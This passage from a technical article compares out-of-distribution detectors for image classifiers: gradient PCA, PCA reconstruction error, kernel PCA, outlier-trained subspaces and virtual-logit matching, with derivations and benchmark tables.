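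A third theorem gives the necessary condition that the features of all possible inputs span more dimensions than those of ID inputs. This condition can fail in two ways. If the ID features vary in every direction, even slightly, nothing lies outside their subspace, and a detector needs a cutoff for how far a feature can lie from the ID features. If the network maps unfamiliar inputs into the same subspace as familiar ones, as in the linear model above, there is no departure from the subspace to detect. Seleznova and colleagues note that neural collapse makes the first failure less likely for features near the output, but that it is unclear whether OOD features reliably leave the ID subspace.

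Seleznova and colleagues therefore use gradients as features. A gradient lists how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each weight. In well-trained networks, inputs of the same class tend to have similar gradients, so in-distribution gradients lie close to a subspace with about one dimension per class. Because a gradient has many more entries than a feature vector, they expect fewer out-of-distribution gradients to fall into that subspace by chance. GradPCA finds the subspace by applying PCA to the average gradient of each class, and flags inputs whose gradients lie too far from it.

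| ID set and network | GradPCA AUROC (%) | Mahalanobis AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, pretrained on a larger dataset | 94.01 | 90.71 |
| CIFAR-100, trained from scratch | 86.04 | 83.72 |
| ImageNet, pretrained on a larger dataset | 82.10 | 74.72 |
| ImageNet, trained from scratch | 90.22 | 43.59 |

GradPCA did better in all four cases, which fits the idea that gradients separate the inputs more cleanly. The comparison isn't a direct test of the theorems, because the two methods differ in scoring as well as features.

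The last Mahalanobis result is an average, and it is worse than guessing. On the same network, the Mahalanobis distance reached 91.93% on textures but only 23.30% on plants and animals, so most of the plants and animals had smaller distances than the ID test images did. Those ID images came from ImageNetV2, a newer collection that imitates the original test set, and may themselves lie unusually far from the training data. Either way, dividing by small variances magnified differences that did not make the plants and animals stand out.

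## When does reconstruction error from the principal subspace detect unfamiliar inputs?

A detector can use the low-variance directions without dividing by their variances. SubspaceAD, for example, detects defects by measuring the length of the residual outside the principal subspace. On image classifier features, the same score has sometimes beaten the Mahalanobis distance and sometimes done no better than guessing.

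Fitting the detector means finding the overall mean $\mu_0$ of the training features and their principal directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, in order of decreasing variance. Scoring a new feature vector $x$ then takes four steps:

1. Subtract the mean to get the offset $x-\mu_0$.
2. Measure the offset along each of the first $k$ directions, $y_i = u_i^\top(x-\mu_0)$, and ignore the other directions.
3. Rebuild the feature vector from these $k$ numbers: $\hat x = \mu_0 + \sum_{i\le k} y_i u_i$.
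4. Take the length of what the rebuilt vector lacks: $e(x) = \lVert x-\hat x\rVert$.

This length is the reconstruction error. The difference $x-\hat x$ contains exactly the steps along the discarded directions, and these are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras

$$e(x)^2 = \sum_{i>k} y_i^2 .$$

Researchers usually choose the smallest $k$ that reaches a set share of the training variance, often between 90% and 99%.

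### How the error relates to the Mahalanobis distance

The marginal Mahalanobis distance weights each squared offset $y_i^2$ by $1/\lambda_i$. The reconstruction error gives no weight to the first $k$ directions and equal weight to the rest.

Suppose a feature space has four principal directions with variances 9, 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and the detector keeps the first two. The last column of the table replaces the two discarded variances with their average.

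| Offsets along the four directions | Squared reconstruction error | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Same, with discarded variances averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.0125 | 26 | 2.5 |
| 0, 0, 0.112, 0 | 0.0125 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 15, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The first two inputs have the same reconstruction error, although the first is five standard deviations from the mean along the last direction and the second is ordinary. The third input is also five standard deviations from the mean, but its error is zero because its offset lies entirely inside the principal subspace.

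Reconstruction error is the length of the residual, so it depends mostly on the discarded directions with the most variance. In the medical images studied in *MaRS*, fewer than a third of the residual's directions held over 90% of its variance. Out-of-distribution inputs stood out more along the other directions, which contribute little to the error.

Removing the principal subspace exposes offsets that Euclidean distance would hide. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) points out that nearest-neighbour distances depend mainly on the few directions with large variance, so a small anomaly in the residual barely changes them. Its example is sensor noise, which shows up mainly in the residual.

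Probabilistic PCA, a statistical model behind ordinary PCA, makes the relation to the Mahalanobis distance exact. It describes a feature vector as

$$x = \mu_0 + Wz + \epsilon .$$

Here $z$ is a list of $k$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Column $i$ of $W$ is $u_i$ multiplied by $\sqrt{\lambda_i-\sigma^2}$. The variance along a kept direction is then $(\lambda_i-\sigma^2)+\sigma^2=\lambda_i$, as in the data, and along a discarded direction it is $\sigma^2$. The value of $\sigma^2$ that fits best is the average of the discarded variances. Under this model, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

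$$\sum_{i\le k}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i} \;+\; \frac{e(x)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

and the negative log-likelihood of $x$ is half of this plus a constant. Lendering and colleagues use this connection to justify the score in SubspaceAD.

Reconstruction error simplifies the Mahalanobis distance in two ways. It treats all the discarded directions as equally variable, which hurts detection little if their variances are similar or if there are too few data to estimate them separately. It also ignores where an input lies inside the subspace, but this matters little if unfamiliar inputs mostly leave the subspace.

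Engineers who monitor chemical plants and other industrial processes have long used both terms of the sum. They fit PCA to sensor readings from normal operation, then track the first term, called Hotelling's $T^2$, and the squared error $e(x)^2$, called the squared prediction error or $Q$ statistic. If a leak breaks the usual relation between a pressure and a flow rate, $Q$ rises even when both readings are within their normal ranges. If the plant runs unusually fast but the readings keep their usual relations, $T^2$ rises instead.

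### Good results at the last layer, poor ones further in

Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, applied reconstruction error to the features of image classifiers. They were concerned that detectors that model only the principal subspace can miss some OOD inputs. An OOD feature vector can land close to the training features after projection, and then only the residual distinguishes it from them.

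They trained one network on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN house numbers, and tested each network on two OOD sets. They used TinyImageNet, which was not one of the test sets, to choose the share of variance to keep. The table shows AUROC for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as the OOD inputs. The last column uses kernel PCA, a nonlinear version of PCA.

| Layer | Features | Directions that hold 99.5% of the variance | Mahalanobis (%) | Reconstruction error (%) | Kernel PCA error (%) |
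|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outermost | 512 | 29 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 93.9 |
| Middle | 256 | 239 | 86.4 | 48.5 | 92.4 |
| Innermost | 512 | 463 | 94.6 | 77.2 | 98.5 |

At the outermost layer, the reconstruction error detected OOD inputs better than the Mahalanobis distance on all six pairs of ID and OOD sets, by 0.2 to 3.7 points. At the inner layers it did better in only five of 14 comparisons, and on house numbers at the middle layer of the CIFAR-10 network it was slightly worse than guessing.

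The outermost features are well suited to this score. The training features there span only 85 of the 512 dimensions, and 29 directions hold nearly all of their variance, so an unfamiliar input's features can fall outside the subspace in hundreds of directions. At the middle layer, a subspace with 99.5% of the variance leaves only 17 of the 256 directions outside it. This may partly explain the failure there, though Ndiour and colleagues tuned the share of variance for each case and may have used a different one at that layer.

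They attribute the failure to the shape of the data. PCA describes a flat subspace, but they expected features from the inner layers to lie on curved surfaces. The large gain from kernel PCA at both inner layers supports this explanation but doesn't rule out others.

Fitting the score takes fairly little data. When Ndiour and colleagues fitted their CIFAR-100 detectors on as little as a fifth of the training set, AUROC fell by less than one point in most cases, but by more than five in a few.

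### Why the plain error fails on an ImageNet network

The good results at the last layer did not carry over to a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) kept the 256 of its 2,048 feature directions that hold about 90% of the variance. The reconstruction errors of ID and OOD images overlapped so much that the score seemed nearly useless.

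Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The table gives AUROC on the ResNet-50 for four OOD sets. The last column gives the AUROC of the reconstruction error when every feature vector is scaled to length 1 before fitting PCA.

| OOD set | Mahalanobis (%) | Plain reconstruction error (%) | Error on features of length 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
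| iNaturalist (plants and animals) | 52.65 | 52.01 | 83.41 |
| SUN (scenes) | 42.41 | 44.86 | 79.93 |
| Places (scenes) | 41.79 | 45.19 | 73.83 |
| Textures | 85.01 | 87.77 | 98.29 |
| Average | 55.47 | 57.46 | 83.86 |

The plain reconstruction error and the Mahalanobis distance failed on the same images. Both detected textures fairly well but ranked most scenes as more familiar than the ImageNet test images. The comparison isn't exact, because the Mahalanobis score here combines distances from several layers. But the shared failures suggest that the problem is in the features and not just in how a score weights the directions.

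Guan and colleagues found the cause by splitting the error into two factors. The offset $x-\mu_0$ is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. One of the other sides is its projection onto the principal subspace, and the remaining side is the residual. If $\theta$ is the angle between the offset and its projection, the residual's length is

$$e(x) = \lVert x-\mu_0\rVert \,\sin\theta .$$

ID offsets made small angles with the principal subspace, and OOD offsets made larger ones on all four OOD sets. But OOD offsets were also shorter, which cancelled the effect of their larger angles on reconstruction error. For example, an ID offset of length 20 with a sine of 0.5 has an error of 10, and so does an OOD offset of length 12.5 with a sine of 0.8.

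The difference in length does not depend on a few extreme images. The average squared length of the offset was 393 for ImageNet, compared with at most 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN, 334 for Places and 388 for textures. The actual gaps must be larger, because Guan and colleagues allowed for the skewed distribution of the features by increasing the OOD variances by 45%, the most their model permits, while leaving the ID variances alone. Textures came closest to the ImageNet figure, which may be one reason the plain error still worked on them. Guan and colleagues did not explain why the features of unfamiliar images vary less.

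*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) supports the explanation. When all feature vectors were scaled to length 1 before projection, so that differences in length could not hide differences in angle, OOD images tended to have longer residuals than ImageNet images on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

ResNet-50 features do not always have this problem. In the ImageNet test by Chen and colleagues, which used similar OOD sets, the residual length reached an AUROC of 84.01% and the Mahalanobis distance reached 86.64%.

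Results on small images vary just as much. Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested the plain error on a WideResNet (a wider variant of the ResNet) trained on CIFAR-10. The error's AUROC was 66.33% on LSUN scenes shrunk to fit the network, whereas Ndiour and colleagues had reported 95.3% for shrunken LSUN scenes with a CIFAR-10 ResNet. On small patches cut from LSUN scenes, the error reached 96.27% with the WideResNet, so its success can depend even on whether the test images are shrunk or cropped.

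Scaling the features to length 1 removed most of this variation. On the shrunken scenes AUROC rose to 92.37%, and on the cut-out patches it fell only slightly, to 95.14%. The average over five OOD sets rose from 74.82% to 91.28%.

### Dividing by feature length and adding the logits

Guan and colleagues corrected for length by dividing the error by the length of the original feature vector:

$$r(x)=\frac{e(x)}{\lVert x\rVert}=\frac{\lVert x-\mu_0\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\,\sin\theta .$$

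Dividing by $\lVert x-\mu_0\rVert$ would have left only the sine, but their choice retains some information about length. A feature vector close to zero is still about $\lVert\mu_0\rVert$ from the mean, so the fraction in front of the sine becomes large. Short feature vectors, which made OOD inputs hard to detect with the plain error, can therefore raise the corrected error.

The corrected error was usually smaller for ID images than for OOD images, but Guan and colleagues still described the separation as weak. They did not propose it as a detector by itself. Instead, they multiplied it into scores based on the logits, since the part of the features outside the principal subspace may contain information that the logits lack. With the energy score, the combined measure of familiarity is

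$$D(x) = \bigl(1-r(x)\bigr)\,\log\sum_c \exp(\ell_c),$$

where $\ell_c$ is the logit of class $c$. Suppose two images both have a log-sum of 15. If the first has a corrected error of 0.2 and the second 0.5, their combined scores are 12 and 7.5, so the second looks less familiar. Unlike virtual-logit matching, which adds a rescaled residual to the logits as an extra class, this product needs no scaling constant.

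The table shows averages over the four OOD sets for the ResNet-50. ReAct is a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits and the energy score.

| Score | AUROC alone (%) | AUROC with the error (%) | FPR95 alone (%) | FPR95 with the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 81.99 | 84.60 | 66.95 | 62.71 |
| Energy | 86.17 | 88.81 | 58.41 | 49.50 |
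| ReAct | 92.95 | 95.78 | 31.43 | 18.66 |

The error improved all three scores, and with ReAct it cut by about 40% the share of OOD images wrongly accepted. The gain was largest on textures, where ReAct's AUROC rose from 89.80% to 95.95%. It rose by less than two points on each of the other three sets. Textures were also the only set where the plain error had worked on its own.

On a MobileNet, adding the error raised ReAct's average from 88.75% to 91.65%. The benefit was less consistent on small images. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding the error raised the AUROC of both energy and ReAct by about a point or less but slightly worsened their FPR95, from 24.71% to 25.19% for energy and from 25.90% to 27.49% for ReAct.

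With ImageNet and CIFAR-100 as the ID sets, the combined detector's AUROC declined only slowly as Guan and colleagues reduced the number of directions in the subspace, and the detector still worked well when the subspace held just 70% of the variance.

### Kernel PCA

Fang and colleagues suggested instead that the failure occurs because no flat subspace separates the ID features from the OOD features. They proposed mapping the features nonlinearly before applying PCA, a method called kernel PCA. A kernel is a function of two feature vectors that equals the inner product of their mapped versions, so choosing a kernel amounts to choosing a map.

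They took their choice of kernels from an existing detector that scales all feature vectors to length 1 and measures the distance to the nearest training example. This detector works much worse without the scaling. Their first kernel, the cosine kernel, therefore does nothing but scale each vector to length 1:

$$\phi(x)=\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

The last column of the ResNet-50 table above shows the results of PCA on the scaled features. This method is close to the correction by Guan and colleagues, but it scales the features before the fit, so the scaling also changes the mean and the principal directions.

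The second kernel applies a Gaussian to distances between scaled vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2\right).$$

Two nearby inputs have a kernel value close to 1, so their mapped vectors point in almost the same direction. For distant inputs, the value is close to 0 and the mapped vectors are nearly perpendicular. If an input is far from all the training examples, its mapped vector is therefore nearly perpendicular to all of theirs, and a subspace fitted to the training set can't reconstruct it. This makes the reconstruction error behave more like a nearest-neighbour distance.

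The constant $\gamma$ determines how close two inputs must be to count as near. If it is very large, all inputs are perpendicular to each other and PCA finds no structure. If it is very small, the result approaches that of ordinary PCA.

The exact Gaussian map has infinitely many dimensions, so Fang and colleagues approximated it with 4,096 numbers. For each number, they took a random weighted sum of the features, added a random constant, and took the cosine of the result. They then applied PCA to these numbers as before.

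*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a longer paper with the same main title, replaces the random numbers with kernel values for 2,048 chosen training images, called landmarks. The table compares the versions on the same ResNet-50 and OOD sets.

| Map applied before PCA | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.46 | 84.41 |
| Gaussian, no scaling | 50.60 | 94.88 |
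| Scaling to length 1 | 83.86 | 58.40 |
| Scaling, then polynomial kernel | 77.95 | 68.01 |
| Scaling, then Gaussian with random numbers | 87.53 | 48.60 |
| Scaling, then Gaussian with landmarks | 91.02 | 38.15 |

Scaling accounts for 26 of the 34 points between the first row and the last. It is strictly a nonlinear map, but a very simple one, so these results fit the length explanation at least as well as the idea that the features lie on a complicated curved surface. The Gaussian kernel did help once the features had the same length.

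According to the 2025 paper, scaling helps because it brings the mean of the OOD features closer to the ID mean. OOD features are shorter, so without scaling their mean lies far from the ID mean, and subtracting the ID mean from them gives misleading projections. This explanation seems incomplete, because an offset from the ID mean would normally make OOD inputs easier to detect. The offset can fail to help only if most of it lies inside the principal subspace, where it doesn't contribute to the reconstruction error. The shrinking residual that Guan and colleagues described explains the benefit more directly.

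It is also unclear why the Gaussian kernel failed without scaling here but made the inner layers useful for detection in the study by Ndiour and colleagues. They chose its width with the help of OOD images from TinyImageNet. A width too narrow for unscaled features would make every input almost perpendicular to every other in the kernel's feature space, and the score would be close to chance, as in the second row.

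The landmarks that worked best were the training images about which the classifier was least confident, as measured by the log-sum of the exponentiated logits. Choosing landmarks at random lowered AUROC from 91.02% to 87.17%, and choosing the highest-confidence images lowered it to 83.79%. Fang and colleagues argue that low-confidence images lie near the edge of the training data. With more landmarks there, unusual ID images have smaller reconstruction errors, so the detector can use a stricter threshold without rejecting them.

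Kernel PCA also needs much less memory and time than nearest-neighbour search. The search stores all 1,281,167 training features in about 20 gigabytes and takes about 16 milliseconds per image. The landmark version of kernel PCA uses about 83 megabytes and takes about 0.2 milliseconds per image.

When multiplied by the ReAct score in the same way, the kernel versions reached 95.98% with random numbers and 96.79% with landmarks. Guan and colleagues had already reached 95.78% with their simple correction, so most of kernel PCA's advantage disappears once the detector also has a strong logit-based score.

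On a vision transformer (ViT-B) pretrained on a larger image collection, however, the Mahalanobis distance did better than kernel PCA. Its average AUROC was 90.69%, compared with 88.92% for kernel PCA with landmarks and 87.34% with random numbers. Its 55.47% on the ResNet-50 is therefore a poor predictor of its performance on other networks. Müller and Hein improve the Mahalanobis distance on many networks by also scaling the features to length 1.

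### Learning the subspace from outlier examples

All of these methods choose their subspace using only ID features, so OOD features are not guaranteed to fall outside it. Shen and colleagues proposed RecOE, which uses example outliers to find a better subspace. It builds on outlier exposure, which also trains the classifier on images from outside its classes, as stand-ins for the OOD inputs it may later receive.

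RecOE learns two subspaces, one for ID features and one for outlier features, and adjusts the network at the same time. It first scales each feature vector to length 1. The squared reconstruction error in the ID subspace is $E_{\text{in}}$ and the one in the outlier subspace is $E_{\text{out}}$, each measured from the mean of its own group. The score is

$$S(x)=E_{\text{out}}(x)-E_{\text{in}}(x),$$

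which is high when the ID subspace reconstructs an input better than the outlier subspace does.

The training loss adds three terms to the usual classification loss. The first is each group's reconstruction error in its own subspace. The second penalises an image if the other group's subspace reconstructs it with an error below a set margin. The third penalises directions that the two subspaces share. On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues set the margin to 5, but the squared error of a feature vector scaled in this way can't exceed 4. The second term therefore never reached zero, and training kept pushing the groups apart.

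On CIFAR-10, RecOE reached an average AUROC of 98.68% and an FPR95 of 4.36%, compared with 97.53% and 13.76% for ordinary outlier exposure. Removing the penalty for reconstructing the wrong group lowered AUROC to 94.57%, while removing the penalty for shared directions lowered it only to 98.40%.

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, RecOE averaged 91.06%, compared with 81.58% for ordinary outlier exposure. But kernel PCA with landmarks did almost as well, at 91.02%, without using outliers or changing the network. Shen and colleagues compared RecOE only with the earlier kernel PCA versions.

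Two further tests help explain RecOE's performance. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the two subspaces, AUROC was 88.18%, about four points above ordinary PCA on scaled features. When they trained and tested RecOE with the ID subspace alone, AUROC was 90.58%. Comparing an input with a second subspace therefore adds only about half a point.

The improvement was very uneven across the OOD sets. RecOE's AUROC was 98.39% on iNaturalist's plants and animals, 15 points above PCA on scaled features, but 88.80% on textures, almost 10 points below the same baseline. The outliers came from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that has many kinds of plants and animals but is mostly pictures of objects, so they were probably much more like the iNaturalist images than like close-up textures.

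RecOE also did worse when its outliers were less varied. When Shen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set and 800 others as the outliers, RecOE's AUROC was 80.78%, five points below that of ordinary outlier exposure. Its FPR95 was still better, at 63.57% compared with 69.17%.

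## How does virtual-logit matching combine the residual with the classifier's output?

Wang and colleagues designed virtual-logit matching (ViM) to use both the residual and the logits, because each misses information that the other captures. The length of the residual does not depend on which class an input resembles, and differences in the null space of the final layer do not affect the logits. ViM treats a long residual as evidence for an imaginary extra class that contains all OOD inputs, and includes this class in the softmax alongside the real ones.

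### From residual to virtual logit

Fitting ViM takes the training features and the final layer's weights and biases, but no class labels. The method has five steps:

1. Shift the origin so that the bias vanishes. The logits are $\ell = Wx+b$. ViM measures every feature vector from the point $o=-W^{+}b$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $W$, and the logits become $W(x-o)$. For example, if a single feature gives the logit $2x+6$, the new origin is $-3$ and the logit is $2(x+3)$.
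2. Find the principal subspace. Stack the shifted training vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, compute the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, and keep the $D$ with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Measure the residual length $r(x)=\lVert R^\top (x-o)\rVert$, where the columns of $R$ are the discarded eigenvectors.
4. Multiply this length by a constant $\alpha$, which is the average largest logit on training images divided by their average residual length. Wang and colleagues fitted ViM on 200,000 random training images.
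5. Append $\alpha r(x)$ to the logits as the virtual logit and compute its softmax probability:

$$\mathrm{ViM}(x)=\frac{e^{\alpha r(x)}}{e^{\alpha r(x)}+\sum_c e^{\ell_c}}.$$

The new origin $o$ is a point where every logit is zero, if one exists. One always exists when the class weight vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many features as classes. A ViT-B has fewer features than ImageNet has classes, so in general no such point exists, and $o$ is instead a point where the logits are as close to zero as possible. ViM can still be used in this case because its formula uses the network's actual logits, and $o$ is only the reference point for the residual.

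The subspace also differs slightly from that of ordinary PCA, which subtracts the mean $\mu_0$ of the training features. ViM subtracts $o$ instead, so it also counts the offset from $o$ to the mean as variation. If the mean lies far from $o$, the first direction that ViM keeps points roughly from $o$ towards the mean.

### The ranking is a sum of two scores

Write $p$ for the ViM score and $S$ for the sum $\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$. Then $1/p - 1 = S/e^{\alpha r(x)}$, and taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

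$$-\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)=\alpha r(x)-\ln\sum_c e^{\ell_c}.$$

The left side increases with $p$, so ranking inputs by either side gives the same order as ViM. The last term, including its minus sign, is the energy score. ViM therefore ranks inputs by the scaled residual length plus the energy score, and the softmax only maps this sum to a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a network has three classes and $\alpha = 2$. The table compares three images. The first two have the same logits but residuals of different lengths. The third has the shorter residual and a smaller maximum logit.

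| Logits | Residual length | Virtual logit | Virtual logit minus log-sum-exp | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 3 | 6 | −2.00 | 0.12 |
| 8, 2, 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 3 | 6 | 1.83 | 0.86 |

The energy score doesn't distinguish the first image from the second, and the residual doesn't distinguish it from the third, but ViM gives the first image a low score and the other two high scores.

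The score is not a calibrated probability of being OOD, so the threshold has to be chosen from data. The constant $\alpha$ is set so that the virtual logit and the largest real logit are equal on average over the training images, and an image where the two are equal scores just under one half.

Matching the averages only roughly balances the two terms, since the ranking depends on how much each term varies across inputs. If every residual were longer by the same amount, the residuals would separate the inputs just as well, but $\alpha$ would shrink and they would affect the ranking less. Wang and colleagues tested this scaling on two networks by multiplying $\alpha$ by various factors. Some factors improved detection on particular OOD sets, but a factor of 1 was best overall.

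### Results on BiT

The main test used BiT, a ResNet variant trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang and colleagues built one of the four OOD sets, OpenImage-O, by having people check 17,632 varied photographs one by one. The table gives AUROC for each set, then the averages.

| Score | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
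| Largest softmax probability | 84.16 | 79.80 | 87.92 | 57.12 | 77.25 | 77.83 |
| Energy | 84.77 | 81.09 | 84.47 | 63.59 | 78.48 | 79.68 |
| Residual alone | 80.58 | 97.66 | 76.76 | 81.57 | 84.14 | 56.23 |
| ReAct | 88.94 | 90.64 | 91.45 | 67.07 | 84.53 | 61.38 |
| Mahalanobis | 83.10 | 97.33 | 85.70 | 80.37 | 86.62 | 53.34 |
| ViM | 91.54 | 98.92 | 89.30 | 83.87 | 90.91 | 41.46 |

ViM beat both of its components on every set. On OpenImage-O it gained almost 7 points over the better component, which suggests that the two measure different things.

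The residual alone put fewer than 3% of pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images in the wrong order on textures, but 23% on iNaturalist. The average residual length was 8.16 for textures, 5.16 for ImageNet-O, 5.04 for OpenImage-O and 4.65 for iNaturalist, and the residual's AUROC falls in the same order. Wang and colleagues add that the iNaturalist images call for subtle distinctions between similar classes, which the residual ignores. Consistent with this, the Mahalanobis distance, which uses the class means, did about as well as the residual on textures and ImageNet-O but 9 points better on iNaturalist. ViM came third on iNaturalist, behind ReAct and KL matching, which compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class and reached 92.95%.

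Including ImageNet-O in the comparison unfairly favours feature-based scores. As Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein explain in *In or Out?* (2023), its creators chose images that an ImageNet classifier labelled with high confidence, which puts scores based on the classifier's output at a disadvantage. Without this set, ViM still has the highest average, at 93.3%, but its lead over the runner-up falls from 4.3 points to 2.9. The runner-up is then ReAct, at 90.3%, instead of the Mahalanobis distance, at 88.7%.

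### Vision transformers and other networks

ViM's advantage nearly disappeared on a ViT-B that had learned the roughly 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K before its training on the usual 1,000.

| Score on the ViT | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average AUROC (%) | Average FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 97.11 | 93.39 | 98.66 | 90.46 | 94.90 | 22.43 |
| Residual alone | 92.72 | 92.21 | 98.57 | 88.23 | 92.93 | 30.23 |
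| Mahalanobis | 97.48 | 94.24 | 99.54 | 92.81 | 96.02 | 19.45 |
| ViM | 97.61 | 95.34 | 99.41 | 92.55 | 96.23 | 18.07 |

The Mahalanobis distance was slightly better on two of the four sets, but ViM needs less computation. It adds about as much as one more pass through the final layer, while the Mahalanobis detector has to compute a distance to each of 1,000 class means.

With this ViT, the residual reached 98.57% on iNaturalist, its worst set with BiT, but only 92.21% on textures, its best set with BiT. The short residuals of the iNaturalist images with BiT must therefore depend on BiT's features and not only on the images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the ViT does worse on textures because transformers respond strongly to small patches of an image, and a patch of texture can look like part of a familiar object.

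ViM had the highest average AUROC on each of four more networks, but by small margins. It scored 89.22% on a ResNet-50d, compared with 88.33% for the Mahalanobis distance and 87.01% for the residual alone. On DeiT, a transformer trained only on ImageNet, the three scores were 85.25%, 85.03% and 84.15%. ViM's FPR95 on DeiT was 69.95%, worse than the 66.43% for plain softmax confidence.

ViM requires choosing $D$, the dimension of the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 of BiT's 2,048 directions, one for each class, reasoning that each class might occupy roughly one direction. A network with fewer features than classes doesn't have enough directions for this, so for such networks they suggest keeping between a third and two thirds of the directions. They kept 512 of the ViT's 768. On both networks, the results changed little over a wide range of $D$.

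### Familiar objects in the OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many images in the standard OOD test sets for ImageNet are not OOD. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any ImageNet class, even in the background, and inspected 400 random images from each common test set. ImageNet objects appeared in 59.5% of the images from Places, 20.2% of those from ImageNet-O and 20.0% of those from the version of Textures that Wang and colleagues had used. The shares were much lower for OpenImage-O (4.9%) and iNaturalist (2.5%).

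In its best result, ViM accepted only 4.69% of the texture images on BiT. If a fifth of all the texture images contained an ImageNet object, ViM must have rejected at least three quarters of that fifth, and the benchmark counted those rejections as successes. The residual seems to respond to the look of a close-up texture whether or not the image contains an ImageNet object. This may be useful in practice, but it isn't the same as detecting that an image belongs to none of the classes.

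Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They tested 26 networks and averaged the FPR95 over the 64 classes. ViM beat softmax confidence on 17 of the networks but had the lowest error on only two, a BiT and a small ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network). For one ViT-B, ViM had been the best method on the older test sets, but the Mahalanobis distance was the best on NINCO.

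Pretraining made a large difference. The next table compares networks trained only on ImageNet with networks of the same type pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

| Network | Softmax, ImageNet only (%) | ViM, ImageNet only (%) | Softmax, pretrained (%) | ViM, pretrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 69.5 | 69.4 | 51.9 | 32.6 |
| BiT | 78.8 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 40.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.7 | 65.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |
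| SwinV2-B | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.1 | 54.8 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 65.3 | 72.5 | 50.7 | 53.5 |

Without pretraining, ViM was at most 5 points better than softmax confidence on these networks. Pretraining lowered ViM's error by 37 points on the ViT and 33 on BiT, far more than it lowered the error of softmax confidence. But ViM still did worse than softmax confidence on the pretrained SwinV2 and EfficientNetV2. On a different EfficientNet, pretrained on a larger set of photographs, ViM accepted 89.2% of the OOD images, compared with 63.2% for softmax confidence.

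### Blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the detectors on 17 kinds of simple synthetic images, such as the plain black, white or grey ones that a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector failed a test if it accepted more than 10% of the images. ViM failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With a ConvNeXt, both ViM and the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax confidence rejected them all. With the pretrained ViT, ViM rejected the black images but accepted all the white ones and 46% of the grey ones.

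Müller and Hein explain in *Mahalanobis++* that images with little colour variation often activate the network weakly, which gives them the short feature vectors that Mahalanobis detection tends to miss. Short feature vectors would also cause ViM to fail. If an image's feature vector lies exactly at the origin $o$, its residual length and all its logits are zero. With 1,000 classes, the log-sum-exp is then $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, so the virtual logit minus the log-sum-exp is about −6.9. For a training image whose virtual logit equals its largest real logit, this difference is close to zero if one class dominates. ViM can therefore score a blank image near $o$ as more in-distribution than a typical training photograph. The energy score alone would flag the blank image because its logits are so low, but in ViM the near-zero residual outweighs them.

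### Near and far inputs

ViM does best on OOD images that clearly differ from the training data. The common benchmark in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses NINCO and SSB-hard as near-OOD inputs for ImageNet, and iNaturalist, textures and OpenImage-O as far-OOD inputs. On a ResNet-50, ViM reached an AUROC of 92.68% on the far sets, compared with 85.23% for softmax confidence. On the near sets it scored 72.08%, below softmax confidence at 76.02%.

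The grouping is partly circular because Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD sets by how poorly existing detectors performed on them. ImageNet's classes were too varied for them to sort the sets by meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found ImageNet objects in 41.6% of SSB-hard's images, a problem that no detector can solve.

ViM is weak on near-OOD inputs, probably because they hardly leave the principal subspace. For example, NINCO includes photographs of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, an ImageNet class. The two animals probably produce much the same combinations of features, so a fur seal's residual is unlikely to be long. Even the best detector in that study, a ViT with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the fur seals as in-distribution. Yet a ViT trained to recognise the ImageNet-21K classes correctly labelled 92% of them as fur seals, so the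 pictures contain enough information to identify the animal.

If the residual doesn't separate near-OOD from ID inputs, adding it to the energy score only adds noise. The harm varies by network. Müller and Hein's *Mahalanobis++* reports the following FPR95 values for two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

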